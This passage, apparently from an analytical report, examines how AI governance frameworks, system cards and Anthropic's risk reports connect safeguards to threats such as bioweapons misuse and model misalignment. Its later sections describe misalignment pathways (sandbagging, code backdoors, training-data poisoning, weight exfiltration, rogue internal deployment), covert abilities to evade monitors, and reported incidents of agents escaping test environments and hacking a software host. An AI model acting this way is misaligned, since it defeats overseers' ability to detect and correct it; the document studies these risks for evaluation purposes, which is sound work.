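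One of these cases is emotional conversation with a chatbot. The threat is that users, especially young ones, come to depend on the chatbot or trust it too much. The new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires teams to prevent the chatbot from behaving too much like a person and to set boundaries on the relationship. Other mitigations include age limits, parental controls and classifiers for conversations about self-harm. These mitigations are linked to a threat but not yet to evidence that they work, because Microsoft is still discussing with academics and other companies how to measure their effect.

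Microsoft also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. These figures measure how much reviewing Microsoft did, but not how many products changed as a result.

### What principles can and can't do

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles for AI. Most had settled on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks four things that make principles work in medicine:

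- common aims and a duty to put someone else's interests first
- a professional history with shared norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability

A doctor's duty is to the patient, whereas an engineer at Acme has an employer, customers and users who may all want different things. A doctor who betrays that duty can also lose the right to practise, but the engineer has no licence that can be revoked.

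Mittelstadt adds that agreement on principles hides deep political and moral disagreement. Fairness is an example. Suppose a bank's model predicts perfectly who will repay a loan, and 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, compared with 40 of 100 in another. If the bank lends to everyone who would repay, it approves 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. To approve 50 percent of each, it must refuse ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who won't. Either policy could be called unfair, and a promise to "avoid unfair bias" doesn't specify which kind of unfairness the bank should test for.

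*From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, concedes that the gap between principles and practice is large, partly because people interpret each principle differently. But it argues that designing AI together would be harder without a shared framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes using principles to guide a company's internal audits. Auditors would treat failure to achieve each principle as a risk and investigate it before release. For a hiring tool, the principle "avoid unfair bias" would become the risk that the tool rejects qualified applicants from some groups more often than others, which auditors can test.

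Principles can also address a danger that threat models leave out. OpenAI's principle of "Democratization" opposes concentrating power in a few hands. None of the four risks that the European Commission's Code requires companies to consider covers this, and a model could pass every test for weapons, hacking and loss of control while making its owner far too powerful. Altman proposes making key decisions about AI through democratic processes, but leaves open which decisions those are.

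Mittelstadt is right that principles alone can't guide practice, and companies shouldn't present them as evidence of safety. Principles are more useful for checking the list of threats, which standards such as the Common Criteria leave to the developer.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Voluntary commitments are more specific than principles, so outsiders can check some of them. In 2023, the White House secured eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76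 percent, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the commitment closest to T2. The paper reports an average of 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir. The results table gives it full marks, but the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. Either way, there is little public evidence that companies secure their weights. A zero doesn't prove bad security, because companies had not promised to publish this information and some of it could help someone steal the weights.

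The best result was 92 percent, for watermarking and similar ways to mark AI-made audio and images. This overstates how well the companies did, because half of the 16 made no models that produce audio or images and earned points for having nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84 percent.

Vague commitments were easier to satisfy. Meta earned the point for "protecting children" through partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The red-teaming commitment, by contrast, lists the dangers that tests should cover, including weapons, hacking, bias and models that copy themselves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for all of them.

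Even a perfect score would not show that the measures work, because a company gets the same point for a useless programme for detecting insider threats as for an excellent one. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also praise a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken.

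### NIST's risk labels

The US standards agency, NIST, attaches risks to measures directly. In July 2024 it published a generative AI profile, a companion to its general guidance on managing AI risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines 12 risks in this profile and labels each suggested action with the relevant ones. Three of the actions, in shortened form, are:

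| Suggested action | Risks on the label |
|---|---|
| Evaluate dangerous capabilities and the robustness of safety measures, before and after release | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; information security |
| Plan tests for weapons and cyber misuse before developing highly capable models | CBRN weapons; information security |
| Plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk | CBRN weapons; information security; information integrity |

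These labels are more useful than an unsorted list. Acme could look up T1 under CBRN weapons and T2 under information security, which includes the confidentiality of model weights. It would find no label for T3, because NIST considered only risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. That choice was defensible in 2024, but AI agents have since broken out of their test environments.

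The labels only give topics, though, and don't identify an attacker or a pathway. Some also seem arbitrary. For example, a plan to halt a dangerous system would help if the system were leaking medical records, but the plan isn't labeled under data privacy, so a hospital searching for that risk would miss it.

NIST cites evidence about the risks, such as research finding that language models of the time gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. Its tables of actions have columns for the action, the risks and the people responsible, but none for evidence that the action works. GovAI's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* pointed out that some actions in the draft were not yet possible because they relied on immature technology, such as certain ways of identifying AI-generated content, and suggested sorting actions by how ready the technology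 was.

### China's pairs of risks and countermeasures

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, goes further and builds its whole framework around links between risks and countermeasures. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, sorts risks into three classes: those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. Each class has a matching section of technical countermeasures, and an appendix covers the risks of AI agents. No chapter or appendix is devoted to evidence that the countermeasures work.

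A mitigation in the previous version may only partly address the risk it is paired with. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes how that version deals with nearly thirty risks. One is that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents while it answers. A proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. This might make the model less knowledgeable, but the system could still look up the same material elsewhere. Acme would also need a barrier on the retrieval step.

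For loss of control, the countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These could work on a company's own servers if someone notices the problem in time. They would not work on downloaded copies of open-weight models, and Chinese developers have released many such models. TC260 recognised that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones, but Sheehan and Singer call its answer to open-source risks "unsatisfying" because it amounts to saying developers should better assess how security flaws spread.

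Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's use, intelligence and scale of deployment, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. Like capability thresholds, these levels help to decide how much protection a system needs, but not which step towards harm to block.

The framework was not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn it into technical standards and rules faster than the United States would with NIST's guidance. That could help with evidence, because a technical standard usually needs something an inspector can measure.

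### The MIT list of 831 mitigations

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) is the largest collection, with 831 mitigations extracted from 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including NIST's profile and a draft of the European Commission's Code. AI assistants helped at first, but they missed some mitigations, merged others and invented a few, so people checked the entries against the documents.

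The researchers then built categories from a few documents at a time and revised them whenever something didn't fit. They ended with 23 subcategories in four groups:

- governance and oversight, such as company structures and rules for decisions
- technical and security controls on models and systems
- operational processes, such as testing, monitoring and handling incidents
- transparency and accountability, such as publishing information about risks

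Operational processes formed the largest group, with 295 entries, and only 16 entries did not fit any group. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 entries and risk management for 125, together about 30 percent of the list. The researchers found the term "risk management" so broad that a company could claim to practise it by doing almost anything about risk.

The list does not connect mitigations to risks. The researchers tried sorting by risk, but settled on categories based mainly on the stage of a system's life and on whether a measure was technical or organisational. Many entries did not specify a risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls this a problem, because a company worried about misinformation needs different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities. It says that somebody needs to map mitigations to risks, and sees a promising start in work by Gipiškis and colleagues,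 who link sources of risk to measures.

The list also contains no evidence that its entries work. The researchers define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", but they collected what the documents proposed without testing it, so nobody knows how many of the 831 entries meet that definition.

Acme could still use the list to find ideas, though it would get little help with T3. The researchers note in particular that the documents rarely mention alignment, despite its importance for catastrophic risks. They also warn that how often a measure appears in the documents doesn't show how important it is. If Acme copied the most common entries, it would get more tests and audits, but perhaps nothing that stops its coding agent from switching off the monitor.

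## Model cards, system cards and risk reports

A system card should connect a particular model's safeguards to tests of those safeguards, whereas lists of mitigations like MIT's aren't specific to any model. Anthropic's periodic risk reports contain some of the fullest public explanations so far of how mitigations connect to the threats they are meant to stop.

### From model cards to system cards

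*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that every trained model come with a model card, a page or two recording who built it, what it was for, which data its developers used and how well it worked. Developers would also break the results down by group. One of the paper's examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

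A card like that helps honest users see where a model fails. It doesn't help much with T1, because someone who wants to make a toxic agent is more dangerous if the model works well. System cards, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023, also address deliberate misuse. They describe the filters, account rules and monitoring around a model, and the results of red-teamers' attempts to misuse it.

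The terms "model card" and "system card" now overlap. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that the company's model cards cover limitations, mitigations and safety performance, much of which other developers put in a system card. Google also wrote a separate safety report for its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon.

These documents help outsiders only if developers publish them in time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had published no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to disclose its models' abilities and limitations. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't appeared. Anyone who built a product on the model that week did so without knowing how Google had tested it.

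### Biological misuse in three recent cards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all deal with biological weapons in their newest cards, so T1 is again a convenient threat for comparing them.

#### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rated it High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before a model at that level is released. The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) starts with threat modelling, including a part on biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the card, lists safety training, jailbreak tests and real-time safeguards as the parts that follow. This order makes sense because the threat determines what the safeguards have to stop.

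Several of the biology tests measure what the model can do, though, and not whether the safeguards hold. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three exploratory ones:

- Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and asks the model how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis.
- EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology.
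- A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

The first two fit a different threat from T1. A novice who can't yet make a known toxic agent has little use for a new prediction method, but specialists designing a novel weapon might want one. Bio-Probe is also small. Someone guessing 21 results by coin toss would get at least 14 right about 9 percent of the time.

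A test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, matches the safeguards much better. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio ran the same model with different safeguards. One version lacked the biological classifiers, another had no biological safeguards, and others had all the safeguards that customers would get. One set of requests asked for help evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

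The model refused these requests throughout with all safeguards on. An early version rarely refused with the classifiers off, unlike earlier models that SecureBio had tested the same way. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. After the fix, the model refused every request even without the classifiers.

Testing only the finished product would have missed this problem, because the classifiers were making up for the missing refusals. Acme's bow-tie would then have shown two barriers on a line that had only one. But the benchmark's requests cover only one step towards a weapon, and a fixed set of requests doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to find a jailbreak. OpenAI also made its fix after hearing about this benchmark, so it is worth checking that the model refuses similar requests in different words.

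OpenAI's comparisons with its older models are harder to use because they show progress but not how much risk is left. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. If the share of dangerous requests a safeguard misses falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, a persistent attacker can still usually get past it, as with Acme's classifier.

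#### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Organisations that do useful work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for the other form, Claude Mythos 5.2, through verification programmes.

T1 therefore has two lines on the bow-tie diagram. The safeguards on Fable have to stop dangerous answers, whereas for Mythos much more depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants. A red-team test of Fable's safeguards would provide no evidence about those checks.

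Anthropic's system card covers biological threats in one chapter and safeguards in another, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The tests in the first chapter help establish how much protection the model needs. Anthropic has to attack that protection to find out whether it works. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes paying outsiders to find jailbreaks in the company's classifiers, running other red-team tests and searching for jailbreaks that were already widely available. These tests suit T1 well because a real attacker would probably try the same things. But the most capable model behind those classifiers in February was Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic would need new results for Fable 5.2.

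#### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the clearest structure of the three. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers threat modelling, then tests of the model's abilities, and a later chapter covers tests of the safeguards. The safeguards include training, interventions while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a programme for trusted users.

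Google tests whether these safeguards deal with the full range of dangerous requests (coverage) and whether they hold up against jailbreaks (robustness). A safeguard can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, Acme's classifier might catch every question about nerve agents, however cleverly disguised, but let through plain questions about plant toxins because Acme never trained it on them.

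Google also examines whether the model recognised the capability tests or did badly on purpose, because a low score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can do.

How well this matches T1 depends on which attacks Google considered. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google drew its scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" and used them mainly to prioritise scenarios, which seems reasonable given that uncertainty.

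### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic wrote its February report about the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. For each threat, it describes the pathways, the models' abilities and behaviour, the mitigations and the overall risk, which together are close to a full trace. In shortened form, the summary looks like this:

| Threat | Who or what causes the harm | Main mitigations | Risk |
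|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with powerful access inside an organisation | Monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | People or AI systems, after research speeds up sharply | Monitoring of research abilities, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Classifiers, repair of jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users, weight security | Very low but not negligible |
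| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups, some with expert help | Monitoring of the model's abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The row on known weapons is the best trace because it has an attacker, barriers on more than one line and a way to test the main barrier.

Two of the other rows list ability monitoring as a mitigation, but measuring an ability doesn't reduce it. Anthropic considers the risk in those rows low mainly because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate research or give much help with novel weapons. This inability argument stops working once a model gains the ability. The table would be clearer if it gave that judgement as the reason for the low risk and monitoring as the way to notice when the judgement is out of date. Novel weapons have the highest risk rating, yet Anthropic mentions classifiers there only as a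 possible future measure, though the ones it already uses against known weapons may help.

For each risk, Anthropic assesses how much its own systems add to the danger from other developers' systems, and how large the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment is a useful check on the first because a company can't make the risk look smaller by pointing to competitors with weaker safeguards, which Google's framework allows it to do.

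### The August report and its eight pathways

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. It is 186 pages long, covers the period up to 15 July and deals with three subjects: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. As in February, Anthropic treats known and novel weapons separately. "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" is the new name for sabotage, and its definition is a little wider. It now includes model actions that raise the risk of "significantly harmful" outcomes, not just "catastrophic" ones.

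The report also revealed an internal model, Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a model that stays inside the company might never get one, even though it could still carry out every form of sabotage on Anthropic's list.

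The section on misalignment is the most detailed public attempt to trace a threat like T3. Anthropic names eight pathways, and most of them have an equivalent at Acme:

| Pathway | What it could look like at Acme |
|---|---|
| 1. Broad sandbagging on safety research | The agent does slightly poor work on every safety task |
| 2. Targeted undermining of safety research | It alters one result so that a faulty monitor seems to work |
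| 3. Code backdoors for future models | It leaves a hidden way past security that a later model could use |
| 4. Poisoning future training data | It writes examples that would give the next model bad aims |
| 5. Escape and independent operation | It copies its weights to an outside server and runs there |
| 6. Rogue deployment inside the company | A copy keeps running on Acme's computers without supervision |
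| 7. Undermining research at other AI developers | A customer that builds AI uses the agent, which spoils its work |
| 8. Undermining decisions in major governments | An official relies on the agent's slanted analysis |

Acme's table had an empty row for T3, and this list shows how much that row should have contained. Code review might help with the third pathway but would do little about the eighth. In Acme's earlier example, the agent hides a logging change in a bug fix. This doesn't match any pathway exactly, but it could be a first step towards several of them.

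### Dividing up the harm

Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts, which in plain words are:

total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone planted deliberately

The first two parts cover misalignment that arises naturally in training. Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight pathways by kind of misalignment. It has already seen some of these kinds. Others would be severe but unknown to Anthropic, and could be pervasive (appearing across many situations) or context-dependent (appearing only in particular ones).

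For each kind, the harm depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much damage it would do and how likely the mitigations are to fail. Anthropic supports most of these judgements with a numbered claim:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely is it? | How much damage would it do? | How likely are mitigations to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
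| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, with damage included (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

#### Known misalignment

Claim 2 is that the misbehaviour Anthropic has seen is worrying but not catastrophic. The models mostly seem to be trying too hard to do the job they were given, and Anthropic has found no sign of a hidden aim. But a model doesn't need a hidden aim to cause serious damage, and in February Anthropic counted innocent mistakes as part of this threat. Anthropic also published Claim 2 before reviewing the transcripts of a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

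#### Unknown misalignment

Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, for four reasons:

- Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways and found nothing like it in them.
- When Anthropic deliberately trained a model to be badly misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice.
- A model is very unlikely to behave well throughout training and badly afterwards.
- The alignment tests have held up under stress-testing and give a misaligned model many chances to reveal itself.

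The second reason is the weakest. In the experiment, one way of making a model misaligned produced obvious behaviour, but misalignment that arises by accident might look different. Anthropic became less confident in this reason after the July incident in which AI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

Claim 4 is a weaker version of the same argument, applied to context-dependent misalignment. It is weaker because tests are less likely to trigger behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

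#### Mitigation

Claims 5 and 6 are about stopping the harm. Under Claim 5, a misaligned model would probably have to make several attempts, Anthropic's monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would deal with the problem. This argument applies to damage that staff can undo. Anthropic makes separate arguments for irreversible damage, such as an escape, and for sandbagging, which it thinks is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. It considers use by customers less risky because there is less of it and customers are more cautious.

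For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that its mitigations are "somewhat likely" to work, and it does not claim that the damage would be small. Its low estimate of this risk therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3. Anthropic is relying heavily on the absence of such misalignment, so it needs to be sure it would have noticed any.

### How much rests on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to judge and control them. It isn't in the table, but several other claims depend on it. For those claims, Anthropic argues that it has looked for dangerous misalignment and found none, which is good evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

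Claim 1 could also make two barriers fail together, as the shared cause did on Acme's jailbreak line. If a model can hide its aims during testing, it can probably hide its actions from monitoring too. Some invented figures show how much this matters:

- Acme begins with a 10 percent suspicion that its agent is badly misaligned.
- If the agent can't hide, tests would reveal the misalignment 95 percent of the time, and monitoring would stop the harm 95 percent of the time.
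- If the agent can hide, each would work only 10 percent of the time.
- Acme is 90 percent sure that the agent can't hide.

The tests find nothing, so the chance that the agent is misaligned falls from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent. On average, monitoring fails 13.5 percent of the time. If Acme multiplies these two figures, it gets a 0.2 percent chance of harm getting through. The correct answer is about 0.9 percent, because a misaligned agent that has passed the tests is probably one that can hide, and monitoring rarely stops that kind.

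With these figures, better ordinary tests would hardly help. If Acme's tests caught 99 percent of the agents that can't hide, rather than 95 percent, the answer would still be about 0.9 percent. If Acme instead became 99 percent sure that the agent can't hide, the answer would fall to about 0.12 percent. A developer in this position should spend its next month on evidence for Claim 1.

Anthropic has looked for such evidence. In February, the third of its four claims was that the model couldn't undermine its own assessment, and Anthropic supported this with tests of sabotage and steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking text). The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, looked separately at opaque reasoning (thinking that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning), keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. A model would probably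 need all of these abilities to deceive its developer for long, so a clear weakness in any one would support Claim 1.

However, a model with strong covert abilities could also do badly on these tests by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. In February, Anthropic asked whether sandbagging could have distorted its picture of the model's abilities. Comparing the model with earlier ones partly addresses this. A steady rise in scores from one model to the next is hard to fake, because the weaker models would also have had to sandbag, before they were any good at deception.

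OpenAI has been more cautious about treating a lack of observed failures as evidence. In September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it expanded the card's limitations section to explain that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic would probably agree, but in Claim 1 it argues that the absence is still strong evidence in this case.

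### Pathways nobody has thought of

Claims 7 and 8 cover the other two parts of the total. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so little harm would come through pathways outside the eight. Anthropic's argument is essentially that it thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight.

That is weak support for a claim on which the whole estimate depends. If the missing pathways carried as much risk as the eight together, the risk from natural misalignment would be twice what the detailed analysis suggests, even if Claims 1 to 6 were all correct. The eight pathways in August are also essentially the same as in February, despite an eventful spring and summer. An attack on an outside software project, as in the UK test, doesn't clearly belong to any of them. That attack was far from catastrophic, but it was a way for a model to do harm outside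 the organisation using it.

Anthropic could test Claim 7 by asking a second team to write its own list of pathways without seeing the first. The overlap between the lists gives an estimate of the total number of pathways, much as biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from how many they catch twice. Suppose two teams at Acme each find eight pathways, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 8 / 6, or about 11, of which the teams have found ten. If only four appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 16, of which the teams have found 12. The real total is probably higher, because people who have read the same papers tend to miss the same things. Still, a low overlap would be a clear sign that the list is incomplete.

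Claim 8 is about misalignment that someone plants on purpose. Anthropic considers this risk low because it would be hard to plant a capable backdoor without being noticed, and because few people would gain from a catastrophe. The second reason holds only if whoever plants the backdoor wants the catastrophe. A rival government might only want to spy on Anthropic or slow it down, but the altered model could do far more damage than anyone intended.

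### Why the ratings rose

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that recent cybersecurity incidents were the reason. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, reports that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic found that its classifiers had not covered some contractors' conversations for 11 months. Neither rating went above "low".

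The same review describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but with less confidence. February's summary table had rated it "very low", so either the rating rose or Anthropic had already changed it between the two reports. To follow the ratings, a reader needs a dated list of changes as well as two tables six months apart.

For misalignment, the change probably came more from the evidence than from new models. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described their alignment risk as "low" in one place and "very low" in another, and decided on "very low". Seven weeks later, a report covering Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable Model 2 rated the risk "low".

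In between, Anthropic had based a new rating on the old one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from 24 July, Anthropic noted that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. This is an efficient way to assess a model that is no more capable than an earlier one, but when the earlier rating changes, every rating that depends on it should change as well. A trace could record which model each judgement relies on, so that the affected ratings can be found.

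Anthropic's own description of the threat is another reason for a higher rating. In February, it said sabotage would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. Sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, depending on their goals and on how closely people watched them. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). People may still review that code carefully, but the company has moved some distance from the first case towards the second.

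The ratings are also hard to interpret because they are words rather than numbers. One reader might take "low" to mean a 1% chance, and another a 0.01% chance. Anthropic has good reason not to publish a precise number, since nobody could justify one, but even a broad range would show how much higher "low" is than "very low".

### The dispute over research speed

The most serious outside criticism concerns automated research. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Doubling the speed of AI progress is one way to reach the highest capability threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

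In February, Anthropic supported its "very low" rating mainly with the judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research fully. That argument had a gap, because research can speed up a great deal while people still do part of it. If AI does 60 percent of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, a project takes about 40 percent as long, or goes two and a half times as fast.

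According to the security blog's review, the best models had reached the top of Anthropic's most useful task-based tests by August. Once that happens, a much better model gets the same score as its predecessor, so a company has to rely on surveys of its staff and data about its own work.

METR had access to internal data of this kind. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

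METR's doubling differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. Its baseline is a period when researchers already had some help from AI, so a comparison with research done without AI could give a larger figure. But progress on well-specified tasks may be faster than progress on research as a whole, where someone first has to work out what the task is. These differences have opposite effects, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

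On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is a cautious way to apply a threshold, but it leaves the disagreement about current models unresolved.

Other reviewers were harsher. In November, Mowshowitz, for example, headed his comments on the Fable 5.2 card's treatment of this threat "We Are Being Gaslit Here". He had been much warmer about the August report as a whole. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it was not obliged to disclose, and came away slightly more optimistic, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

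In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google instead found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Both companies could be right, since they have different models and staff. But "end-to-end" is a demanding standard, and the example above shows that automating some parts can double the overall speed.

### Redacted evidence

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic argued that this evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a real concern because faster research elsewhere is part of the threat, but it also gives developers a stronger reason to withhold more informative evidence about it.

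Anthropic has redacted parts of its risk reports from the beginning. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that could directly help people misuse AI, as well as commercially sensitive text that would benefit the public too little to justify the loss. An internal stress-testing team and METR could read the unredacted report, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. February's report has an appendix titled only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't even tell which claim it supports.

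An independent reviewer with full access can make up for part of this. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, in which Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

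For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers February's section on automated research, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. They also got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to point out wherever a conclusion relied on evidence the public couldn't see, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

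These reviews seem to have changed the reports. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the original section on automated research and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It had done the same in March for the sabotage report. An appendix to each review lists the differences between the versions, so readers can see which of METR's opinions changed along with Anthropic's text.

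METR still depends on Anthropic for its access, and one reviewer can't replace the many specialists who would look for mistakes in a public document. Anthropic could reduce that dependence without publishing the sensitive data. It could state which claim each redacted passage supports, and METR could state whether it agrees. The cell in a trace table would then contain the claim and METR's verdict on the hidden evidence, which is much more useful than a redaction alone.

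## Scored audits of company documents

Outsiders can check how much of a trace a company publishes, though not what it redacts. Three groups have turned such checks into scores. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frontier safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, a French non-profit specialising in AI risk management. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices in general for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

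The AI Safety Index came out in July 2026, but the other two audits date from December 2025, and some of the documents have changed since. For example, SaferAI scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which version 3.4 has replaced. The Future of Life Institute mentions that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the December scores are best read as a record of where companies stood in 2025.

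### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable), reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework gets one of seven scores:

- 0%: no mention of the subject
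- 10%: a bare mention
- 25%: partial coverage with few details
- 50%: decent information with important gaps
- 75%: substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90%: comprehensive detail
- 100%: the highest possible standard

Vague wording costs points, so a company that "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that promises it.

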